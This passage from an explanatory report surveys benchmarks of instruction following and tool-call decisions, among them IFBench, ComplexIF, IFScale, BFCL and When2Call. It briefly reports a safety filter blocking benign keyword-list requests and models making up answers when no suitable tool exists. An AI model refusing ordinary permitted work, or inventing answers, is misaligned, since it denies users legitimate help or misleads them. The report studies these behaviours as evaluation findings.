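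A training experiment by Surge AI fits that explanation. The company trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples written in the style of ComplexConstraints. The share of criteria the model met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model from the same family about 60 times its size. Its pass rate on Meta's AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in the result, but the experiment suggests that a modest amount of targeted training can improve instruction following about as much as a huge increase in model size.

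On ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, whose constraints come from IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 48.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.5%. On the tasks that judges graded against rubrics, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope, Opus 4.6 led with 76.5%, ahead of Gemini's 72.9%. Opus 4.6 was one of the three judges, but it also led when GPT-5.5 was the judge, by 73.3% to 71.7%. It may still have had an advantage, because it wrote the rubric tasks and supplied the responses that proved them solvable. Even so, Claude's flat scores on IFBench are better evidence of how it handles exact counts and positions than of how it handles instructions in general.

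### Did IFBench saturate?

Ai2 published the May scores on 11 May 2026 in an article about why IFBench was still useful. According to Jackson, most tests in the Intelligence Index saturate within about six months, meaning their top scores become too close to separate leading models. Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", saying that it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently".

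The May figures don't look saturated, since they run from 54% to 83%, with Claude far below the rest. The announcement gives no newer IFBench scores that would show the gap closing. The top scores, however, had stalled. Artificial Analysis' running results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, now lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The best score has risen by 0.4 points since May.

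MiniMax-M3's scores may explain what the company meant. The model scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of June 2026, well behind Claude Opus 4.8 on 56 and GPT-5.5 on 55, but it ties for second place on IFBench. IFBench can still separate models, but its ranking of the strongest ones no longer helps measure overall ability. The same revision also moved the index towards agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with tools, and IFBench did not suit that focus. If this reading is correct, Ai2 and Artificial Analysis were both roughly right, because they wanted the benchmark for different purposes.

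Although IFBench was removed from the index, Artificial Analysis promised to keep running it on new releases. The three top-scoring models all came out before the summer of 2026, so later models have either scored lower or not been tested yet.

### The newest models

ComplexConstraints is one of the few instruction-following tests with published scores for the models of autumn 2026. The leaderboard in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* lists six:

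| Model | ComplexConstraints (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.8 |

When Surge AI first described the benchmark, the top models scored under 40%. If the company scored both rounds the same way, models have improved a lot on prompts written by professionals, with constraints that depend on each other. The ranking of the six models is much less meaningful. Each of the 75 prompts is worth 1.3 points, so the half-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon is less than one prompt. Claude, which trailed badly on IFBench, is within four points of the lead.

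Xu and colleagues published ComplexIF in November 2026, but they tested older models. The benchmark is useful for this question because it tests successive releases from two developers under the same conditions.

| Successive models | Program-checked tasks passed (%) | Judge-graded tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
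| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |

The margin of error on each figure is about two and a half points. Both of Qwen's changes between generations on the program-checked tasks are well outside it, but the change from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6 on the judge-graded tasks is not, so that generation clearly improved only on exact format. Neither of Claude Sonnet's gains is clearly more than noise. The average model passed only 25.1% of the program-checked tasks and met only 37.5% of the constraints when each was counted separately.

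Developers' announcements add little evidence. OpenAI advertised better instruction following when it released GPT-5.2, but the main strengths listed in its *GPT-6 Astra* are computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This is consistent with Jackson's account of where training effort goes, though a list of selling points is weak evidence about training.

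### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning usually improves instruction following, often by more than a new model generation does. Xu and colleagues ran the same models on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks with reasoning on and off. Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6% of the tasks with reasoning and 22.3% without, and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B passed 28.0% and 16.0%. By comparison, increasing Qwen3.5's size from 4 billion parameters to 27 billion added about seven points. Reasoning can't be switched off in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, but the model passed 23.1% of the tasks on its high setting, compared with 16.5% on medium and 12.7% on low. Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers.

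Turning reasoning on also lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) to between 5,300 and 6,100. For a bookmark card of a few hundred words, the developer would pay mostly for text that no user reads.

Dong and colleagues found the same general pattern with four models on IFEval++. More effort usually raised reliable@10, most for GPT-5-mini, but lowered it for Qwen3-32B. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, describes more exceptions. The team wrote 57 new prompts using the same kinds of constraint as IFEval and ran each four times.

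| Model | Little or no reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, then high effort) | 70.2 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 63.2 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 followed fewer instructions when it reasoned, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed fewer than V3, its counterpart without reasoning. The FlagEval team describes this as a slight tendency to forget instructions and notes that an earlier study found it in the same two model families. But the effect is small. Each of the 57 prompts counts for 1.8 points, so Claude's drop amounts to two or three prompts. The gap between R1 and V3 is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of V3.

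In multi-turn conversations, more of the reasoning models did slightly worse than their counterparts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 92.1% to 88.5% and Qwen3 235B from 87.7% to 83.7%. When the team read some of the DeepSeek and Qwen models' reasoning, they found that it usually recalled the constraints from the start of the conversation, but the reply then failed to meet them. "Forgetting" may therefore be the wrong word for these failures.

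On ComplexIF's conversations, by contrast, reasoning raised Qwen3.5's scores by 12 to 15 points. That family is newer than any model in the table above, and its developers may have fixed the problem. FlagEval's conversations were also easier. Most models already passed about 90% of them without reasoning, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. The losses so far seem specific to particular 2025 models on fairly easy tasks.

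### What makes generations hard to compare

Turning reasoning on can raise a model's score by 15 points, which can be more than the difference between two releases. In ComplexIF's main results, the Claude and Gemini models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off. Qwen3.5 27B scored 22.2% without reasoning, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5%, but it scored 37.6% with reasoning. Its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 28.8% without reasoning. That is an improvement when both Qwen models run without reasoning, but it would look like a decline if only the older model ran with it.

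Less visible settings also affect results. Xu and colleagues switched reasoning off because Qwen3.5 9B, when allowed to reason and made to always pick its most probable next token, fell into repetitive loops and ran out of space on 907 of the 1,245 tasks. With its developer's recommended settings, this happened on about 2% of them. A tester who used one fixed configuration for every model to keep the comparison fair would have recorded a collapse in instruction following that users would never see.

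The other concern is contamination, since a newer model has had more time to encounter a public test or similar practice material. IFEval's constraint types have been public since 2023, and at least one developer trained on them. IFBench has been public since 2025, so some of the steep rise in Grok's and Gemini's scores could come from training on its 58 constraint types. ComplexIF offers a partial check. Its conversations are new, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead there can't come from memorised prompts, but it uses IFBench's constraints, and training on those would still help. ComplexIF didn't include Grok, which had the largest rise, so there is no such check on Grok's scores.

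Finally, testers tend to abandon a benchmark just when it would be useful for comparing old models with new ones. After a trial of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, *FlagEval Findings Report* announced that it would stop running its text problems on later models. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro had solved most of them and warned that some had been on the web for months before the trial. The model did score between 89% and 100% on the puzzles and academic questions, but it scored only 80.7% on the instruction-following prompts, below GPT-5's 88.6%. In multi-turn conversations it scored 87.3%, below the 91.7% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures come from a single run on about 60 items, so the apparent decline may be due to chance. Further runs could have settled whether it was.

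For OpenAI's models, the IFEval++ results end with GPT-5, Ai2's list of IFBench scores ends with GPT-5.5, and the ComplexConstraints leaderboard has only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the three includes both GPT-6 models and earlier ones.

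## How well do models apply many rules at once, or a rule that runs against habit?

The summariser's short prompt has four rules. Real system prompts can grow to dozens of rules as developers add one for each mistake they notice. The best models of 2026 can keep track of far more rules than those of 2025, at least when the rules are simple and don't conflict. But even a single rule can be hard for a model to obey if it has to be applied hundreds of times in a row or contradicts what the model learned in training.

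### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale to find the point where models start dropping instructions. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list. Each word counts as one instruction, and the lists run from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten. The words come from the annual reports of US companies, and a program searches for exact matches, so "accountable" fails if the list has "accountability". The team tested 20 models from seven providers, with five runs at each length.

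At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The models declined in three ways:

| Pattern | What happens as the list grows | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nearly perfect to 150 words or more, then a steeper and more erratic fall | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 |
| Linear | A steady fall over the whole range | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Exponential | A steep fall almost at once, then a floor of 7% to 15% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout |

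Both threshold models reason before they answer. Newer models generally beat older ones, but the newer Claude models did worse. When asked to include 500 specific words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7% of them, while its successors Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included 44.6% and 42.9%.

Position mattered most when the list had about 150 to 200 words, where models missed more words from the last third than from the first. Beyond 300 words, they missed words more evenly across the list, so putting the important rules first stops helping much. When o3 had to include 500 words, it wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word was one of the required words, and its reports fell below the team's threshold for coherence.

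Newer models exceeded these limits in less than a year. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Arize first reran three of the original models and got similar curves. The newer models then scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed.

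DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping required words when the list reached around 750, and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 still included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Some failures were unrelated to keeping track of the list. Claude's safety filter blocked some requests because of the word combinations in them, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and reasonably objected that a coherent report couldn't hold 4,000 required terms.

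Required keywords are about the easiest rules to combine, though, because including one word rarely makes it harder to include another, and the report can get longer to fit them all. Arize treats the result as evidence that long lists of instructions can work, but accepts that it doesn't prove models will follow every kind of instruction.

### Eighty rules for one short essay

Models do much worse when they have to satisfy all the rules in a short text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models for a short essay that satisfied between 10 and 160 rules, all checkable by a program. Five of the rules were always present: a word-count range, a fixed number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote each set of rules in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and a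 table) and put it in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each combination of rule set, format and placement had 20 trials, for a total of 960 per model and 4,800 overall.

The table shows how often an essay satisfied every rule:

| Model | 10 rules (%) | 20 rules (%) | 40 rules (%) | 80 rules (%) | 120 or 160 rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
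| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Compounding explains only part of this. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten rules, and its failures were independent, it would have written a perfect essay about 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual rates were 24% and zero, so it must have become worse at following each rule as the number of rules grew.

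This is more striking because the average rule got easier as prompts grew longer. The five fixed rules, which are harder than the word rules, made up half of a ten-rule prompt but only 3% of a 160-rule prompt. A model that always followed the word rules and followed the fixed rules 60% of the time would satisfy 80% of all rules in the short prompt and almost 99% in the long one, without being any better at either kind. Eliav therefore used the share of perfect essays as the main measure, and also checked that the collapse by 80 rules appears when only the five fixed rules count. Adding rules evidently made the models break others they had been following. One likely reason is that including dozens of required words makes it harder to stay within a word limit.

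No format prevented the collapse. Markdown and plain text usually scored within two or three points of each other, and neither was consistently better, although Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. Format mattered most for Gemini Flash. At 80 rules, the share it satisfied was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of its failed replies contained only the end of what looked like its internal checking of the rules, with no essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

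Eliav's results and Arize's contradict each other less than they seem to. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, and Eliav would count that as a failure because about 50 were missing. But several models scored 100% at 500 words, so the difference in scoring can't explain everything. Eliav's rules were also more varied and had to fit in a short essay. Most of the five models Eliav tested were cheaper ones, and both Qwens had reasoning switched off. Neither experiment shows how GPT-5.5 or its successors would handle 80 mixed rules.

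The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often each one applies. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, an older small model, rules for replacing one word with another. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. Eliav suggests redesigning any prompt that approaches 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across turns or adding a separate check of the output. The advice is sensible, but the experiments didn't test it.

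### Stating a rule and applying it

A model can also fail on a prompt with only one rule if it has to apply the rule many times. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt told the model to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

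In their addition experiment, the prompt described the usual method of adding column by column from the right, and the model had to record the remaining digits, the carry and the result so far after each step. Llama 3.1 70B got 82% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and none with 35-digit numbers. Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%.

Even the correct sums were poor evidence that the model had used the method. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the result of every column. Its record led to 100000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96460, so it must have reached the sum some other way.

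Stating a rule takes the same few lines however long the input is, but applying it reliably takes more work as the input grows, because the model must get every step right and carry the intermediate results forward. Barman and colleagues also tested stating and applying a rule separately, by having models write the rule themselves. Each model read a word problem, wrote a formula for it and then used that formula on a matching problem with different quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the quantities ran to 13 digits.

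Such failures are open to interpretation. Barman and colleagues argue that a good score on a finite test can't establish that a model has learned the general rule. They draw on a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus" that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added small numbers can't prove from those sums that they were adding rather than "quadding". The argument seems right, but a bad score doesn't establish that a model hasn't learned the rule, since people who understand multiplication also make mistakes with 13-digit numbers.

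Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, attribute such mistakes to errors in executing a plan rather than in reasoning. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

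Models also made more mistakes in later turns of a conversation when the team planted mistakes in earlier ones. This happened in larger models too, but reasoning removed the effect. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

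This weakens the case for reading the addition and scanning tests as evidence of a permanent limit. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Barman and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off. The results show only that these models can't be relied on to execute a rule they have been given.

Newer open-weight models still have the problem. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 of them on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which each step combined two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Some values became very large, but accuracy also fell from 59.6% to 33.6% on procedures whose values all stayed below 100. Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error, but as procedures got longer, a growing share of first errors came from using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step.

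The average includes some very small models, but Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, two of the largest, each lost more than 55 points. Model size alone doesn't seem to fix this. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models were better at short procedures but remained unstable on long ones, and that many failures came from looking up the wrong rule when there were many. Panda and colleagues tested no leading commercial models, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so it is unknown how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

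### Soccer where a miss scores a point

A short rule applied only a few times can still be hard to follow if it runs against habit. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a soccer shootout. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads the rules and a commentary and names the winner. The altered versions need the same counting as the real game. In one, a team scores when it misses. In another, the lowest score wins, and in a third, the players shoot a net at a ball. The researchers ran 100 prompts per version on each of 14 models, of which five were cheap, seven were more expensive and two were reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy for five of the seven versions.

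| Version | Cheap models (%) | Expensive models (%) | Reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 98.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Net shot at ball | 98.4 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Misses score | 95.6 | 84.6 | 100 |
| Net shot at ball, and misses score | 96.4 | 83.1 | 100 |

Renaming the objects made little difference, but rewarding misses clearly lowered accuracy in the models without reasoning. Gemma 2 27B fell furthest, from 81% under ordinary rules to 48% when misses were rewarded. A model that ignored the change would still get the ties right, which are about a quarter of the matches, so Gemma was probably applying the new rule some of the time.

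The evidence that habit caused these errors is thin. Models were less certain when they gave wrong answers, and Albright and colleagues accept that the models could have been wrong by chance. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.8% when the team showed models three solved examples, but the comparison isn't fair because the questions for the second test came from the half that models had most often got wrong. Accuracy also fell by a similar amount under ordinary rules, so we can learn little from the drop about absurd ones.

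The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and both reasoning models scored 100% on every version without examples. Reasoning models therefore no longer seem to have much trouble with a simple inversion of a familiar rule. Habits of style may be harder to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes models that often used bullet points even when the prompt strictly forbade them.

In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) could measure habit more directly because they had trained it into the model. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, to make decisions using arithmetic rules on three numbers, such as "take the larger of x + y and y × z". The model had to say, for example, whether the result was positive or which of several records had the lowest result. They then tested it on rules it hadn't seen in training, stating each one in the prompt, and for each new rule they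 found the training rule that agreed with it most often.

Training raised accuracy on the new rules from 38% to 57%. The gain was largest, at 28 to 30 points, when the closest training rule gave the same answer as the new rule, so following the old rule would have worked just as well. When the two rules gave different answers, accuracy rose by 12.6 points with one set of training rules and fell by 2.4 points with another.

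Lai and colleagues also grouped questions in fours, pairing two rules with two inputs so that changing either one changed the correct answer. A model that always ignores the rule can't get all four right. The trained model got all four right in only 9.6% of groups. Jev, a commercial decision service, scored 22% on a different set of rules, and it changed its answers more often when the wording changed than when the same text was repeated. Results from a model with two billion parameters are weak evidence about the leading ones, but the method would work on any of them. Ordinary accuracy can make a model seem to follow a new rule when an old one happens to give the same answer, and grouping the questions this way guards against that.

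### When to hand the procedure to code

The length of an exact procedure is a reason to use a tool. Suppose the summariser's developer asks a model whether every tag in an archive of 5,000 bookmarks is in lowercase. The model can state the rule and easily apply it to five tags, but over thousands of tags, a single slip can make the answer wrong. If the model has a tool that runs code, it can write the rule once as a short program that the computer applies the same way to every tag. Writing the rule is the part of the word problems that Qwen3-32B did well. Using code this way works only for formal rules.

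How much of the procedure the tool performs also matters. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The calculation takes 64 rounds, and an error in any of them makes the result wrong. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four numbers of up to ten digits from one call to the next.

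With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. This is impressive for a model that did badly on Panda and colleagues' 95-step procedures, where it often answered without writing out the steps. It succeeded only when the harness kept its earlier reasoning in the conversation. Another 71 runs, some abandoned during development, never produced an answer. In the runs that gave a wrong answer, the tools worked correctly, but the model miscopied a number, skipped a step or stopped early. Seven long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48.

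A calculator would therefore remove only some of the risk, because the model would still have to keep track of its place in the calculation. A program with a loop does the whole calculation in one call, so the model doesn't have to copy anything. But the model has to recognise that the task is too long to do reliably by itself before it will choose the program, and a long list of tags looks no harder than a short one.

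## How is the decision to call a tool tested, and how well do models do?

To grade a model's decision about whether to call a tool, a tester must know which choice was right. If no rule determines that, the tester has to compare how well the model does with the tool and without it.

### What makes a decision correct

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-part framework on that comparison: need (whether the model falls short without help), utility (how much the tool improves the result) and affordability (whether the improvement is worth the cost).

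For a task $x$, let $s_{\mathrm{NT}}(x)$ be the model's score with no tool and $s_{\mathrm{AT}}(x)$ its score when it has to use the tool, both between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score, the model needs the tool, written $N^*(x) = 1$, when $s_{\mathrm{NT}}(x) < \tau$. The tool's utility is

$$\Delta^*(x) = s_{\mathrm{AT}}(x) - s_{\mathrm{NT}}(x).$$

If calls were free, the best policy would be to call whenever $\Delta^*(x) > 0$. If they cost something, the expected gain has to exceed the cost. And if a budget allows only $K$ calls, the best policy spends them on the set $\mathcal{S}_K^*$ of tasks with the $K$ largest positive gains, for a total of

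$$\mathrm{Gain}_K^* = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}_K^*} \Delta^*(x).$$

A model can need help and still gain nothing from a tool. If it doesn't know the coffee grinder's street price, it needs help, but a search has utility only if it finds a shop's price and the model copies it correctly. Need depends on the model and the task, while utility also depends on the tool. Need also limits utility, since a model that scores 0.95 alone can gain at most 0.05 from a search. It can lose far more if the search returns pages about a different grinder.

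The correct decision is therefore to call the tool when the expected gain exceeds the cost, and to answer directly otherwise. The rule uses expected gain because the model decides before it sees the result, and a sensible search may find nothing. Wu and colleagues grade decisions with the results of both calling and not calling already known, so they describe their optimum as an upper bound.

### Seven models and a search engine

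In the main experiment, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations, such as "National Guards", "Damodaran" and "CDA01". Each model did this without search, with search required, and with the option to search. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of correct claims. The last column shows the score a model would get if it always made the better choice between searching and not searching for each name. Percentages in brackets are the share of names for which the model searched.

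| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
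| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Both Qwen models, Llama and Gemma searched more often than was optimal and scored 5 to 13 points below the optimal score, but they still did much better than they would have without searching. Mistral, by contrast, never searched and scored 13 points lower than it would have by always searching.

No model scored higher when it decided whether to search than when it always searched, so the only benefit of letting models decide was fewer searches. GPT-5.5 made 68% fewer searches and Qwen3-30B-A3B made 44% fewer, and each scored only one point lower than when it always searched.

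Comparing a model's score with that of random choice shows how well it decides when to search. If GPT-OSS had searched for a random 30% of the names, its expected score would have been about $0.61 + 0.30 \times 0.15 \approx 0.66$. It scored 0.72, much better than chance. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models, scored 0.85, exactly what the same calculation gives for random choice. It therefore showed no measurable skill in choosing when to search, although it also had little to gain, since always searching added only one point. Its 0.94 in hindsight probably overstates what good decisions could achieve. GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness, so two answers about the same name would differ even if the search did nothing, and always keeping the better one raises the score.

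When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it searched for about 160 names across 500 paragraphs, with no visible improvement. The searches cost roughly 0.6 cents each, or $0.94 of the $5.80 spent on the whole task. At that rate, a service answering a million such questions a day would spend nearly $1,900 a day on searches.

GPT-OSS scored 0.9 or more on 150 of the 500 names without searching, but fell below 0.9 on 48 of them when forced to search. For the other 350, Wu and colleagues counted an improvement only if the score moved up a band, from low (at most 0.1) to middle or from middle to high (at least 0.9). Search helped with 154 names by this measure, or 31% of the 500. The optimum in the table is to search for 61%, presumably because it counts any gain, however small. How often a model should search therefore depends a good deal on how small an improvement the tester considers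 worthwhile.

The team also gave the models a calculator. Llama 3.2 3B used it on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers and solved only 2% of them. When the team kept only its early calls, on at most 20% of the problems, the model solved 14%. It needed help with the arithmetic but often couldn't make use of the calculator, so its calls had little or no utility.

Models had more trouble with call budgets. They often exceeded an explicit limit and were poor at saving calls for the tasks that would benefit most.

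### Opposite errors with the same accuracy

A single accuracy figure can hide which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 40 need a tool and 60 don't. An eager model calls too readily and a reluctant one not readily enough. These numbers are made up for illustration:

| | Tool needed (40 questions) | No tool needed (60 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model calls** | Eager: 38; reluctant: 18 | Eager: 22; reluctant: 2 |
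| **Model answers directly** | Eager: 2; reluctant: 22 | Eager: 38; reluctant: 58 |

The eager model makes 38 correct calls and 38 correct direct answers, and the reluctant one makes 18 and 58. Both are right 76% of the time, but the eager model's overuse rate is 37% (22 out of 60) and its underuse rate is 5% (2 out of 40). The reluctant model has an overuse rate of 3% and an underuse rate of 55%.

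Which model a developer should prefer depends on the tool. A needless web search costs a fraction of a cent, while skipping a needed one may give the user a wrong price, so the model that searches more often is probably better for the summariser. If the tool issues refunds, the model that calls it less often may be safer.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the questions need a tool. If 80 of the 100 questions needed one and each model kept its error rates on both kinds of question, the eager model's accuracy would rise to 89% and the reluctant one's would fall to 55%. A model that never called a tool would score 60% on the original test, so 76% is less impressive than it looks.

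### BFCL: when every tool is useless

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) describes the standard test of whether models write correct tool calls. The test also includes irrelevance questions, which check whether models can refrain from calling a tool. Each comes with tools that can't help, such as a currency converter for a question about tomorrow's weather, and the model passes if it makes no call. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a public implementation, lists 240 of these questions and another 884 in the "live" part, which uses requests from real people.

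The irrelevance test covers only the right-hand column of the table above. The eager model would score 63%, the reluctant one 97%, and a model that never called a tool 100%. The score means little without results on questions that do need a call.

An experiment in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) shows that choosing a model by its irrelevance score alone can favor one that has become much worse at writing calls. After further training, one version of a small model lost 57 points on the standard function-calling questions but gained 7 points on irrelevance. A second version, trained on cleaned data, kept most of its ability to write calls, but its irrelevance score fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of when models settle on a call, avoids this problem by pairing the irrelevance questions with simple ones that the tools can solve.

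Scores on irrelevance questions rose sharply early on. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 35.6% of them and GPT-4o passed 83.8%, and they wrote that the test was beginning to saturate. But in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still failed many irrelevance questions, with the leading models averaging only 80.2% and the open-weight ones 62.5%. The models in their study include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

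On these figures, a typical leading model of early 2026 called a useless tool about one time in five, no better than GPT-4o two years earlier. The comparison is rough, because an average over several developers can hide one developer's large gains, and the two teams may have used different versions of the test. GPT-5.2 is also several releases behind GPT-6.2. The evidence supports a big improvement between two OpenAI models in 2024 but shows no clear trend since.

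Another gap in the irrelevance test is that it doesn't score what the model does instead of calling a tool. If asked for tomorrow's temperature without a weather tool, a model passes whether it makes up a number or replies that it has no such tool.

### When2Call: three right answers and a wrong one

When2Call, a benchmark that Ross and colleagues built at NVIDIA, sorts each response into four types: a tool call, a follow-up question for missing information, a statement that the request can't be met, and a direct answer. Every question requires a tool, such as a database or a source of live information, so a direct answer is always made up and wrong.

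Most of the test comes from live BFCL questions. A language model produced up to three versions of each one. Suppose the tool looks up a student's record by name and school year. The original question supplies both, so the tested model should call the tool. The second version leaves out the year, so the model should ask for it. The third asks for something related that the tool can't supply, such as the student's grades, so the model should say that it can't help. This kind of mismatch is harder to spot than a currency converter offered for a weather question.

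Of the 3,652 questions in the full test, 1,295 require a tool call, 1,062 require a follow-up question, and 1,295 require an admission that the tools can't help. For models whose internal probabilities are available, the score depends on which of four prepared responses the model assigns the highest probability. The commercial models wrote their own responses to a sample of 300 questions, and a judge sorted those responses into the four types.

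| Model | When2Call accuracy (%) | BFCL irrelevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1 | 36.5 |
| xLAM 7B | 42.7 | 79.8 |

These scores are low. A model that always called a tool would get about 35%, and Llama 3.1 70B did only 11 points better. Size didn't help much. Qwen 2.5 scored 48.9% with 3 billion parameters and 49.2% with 72 billion.

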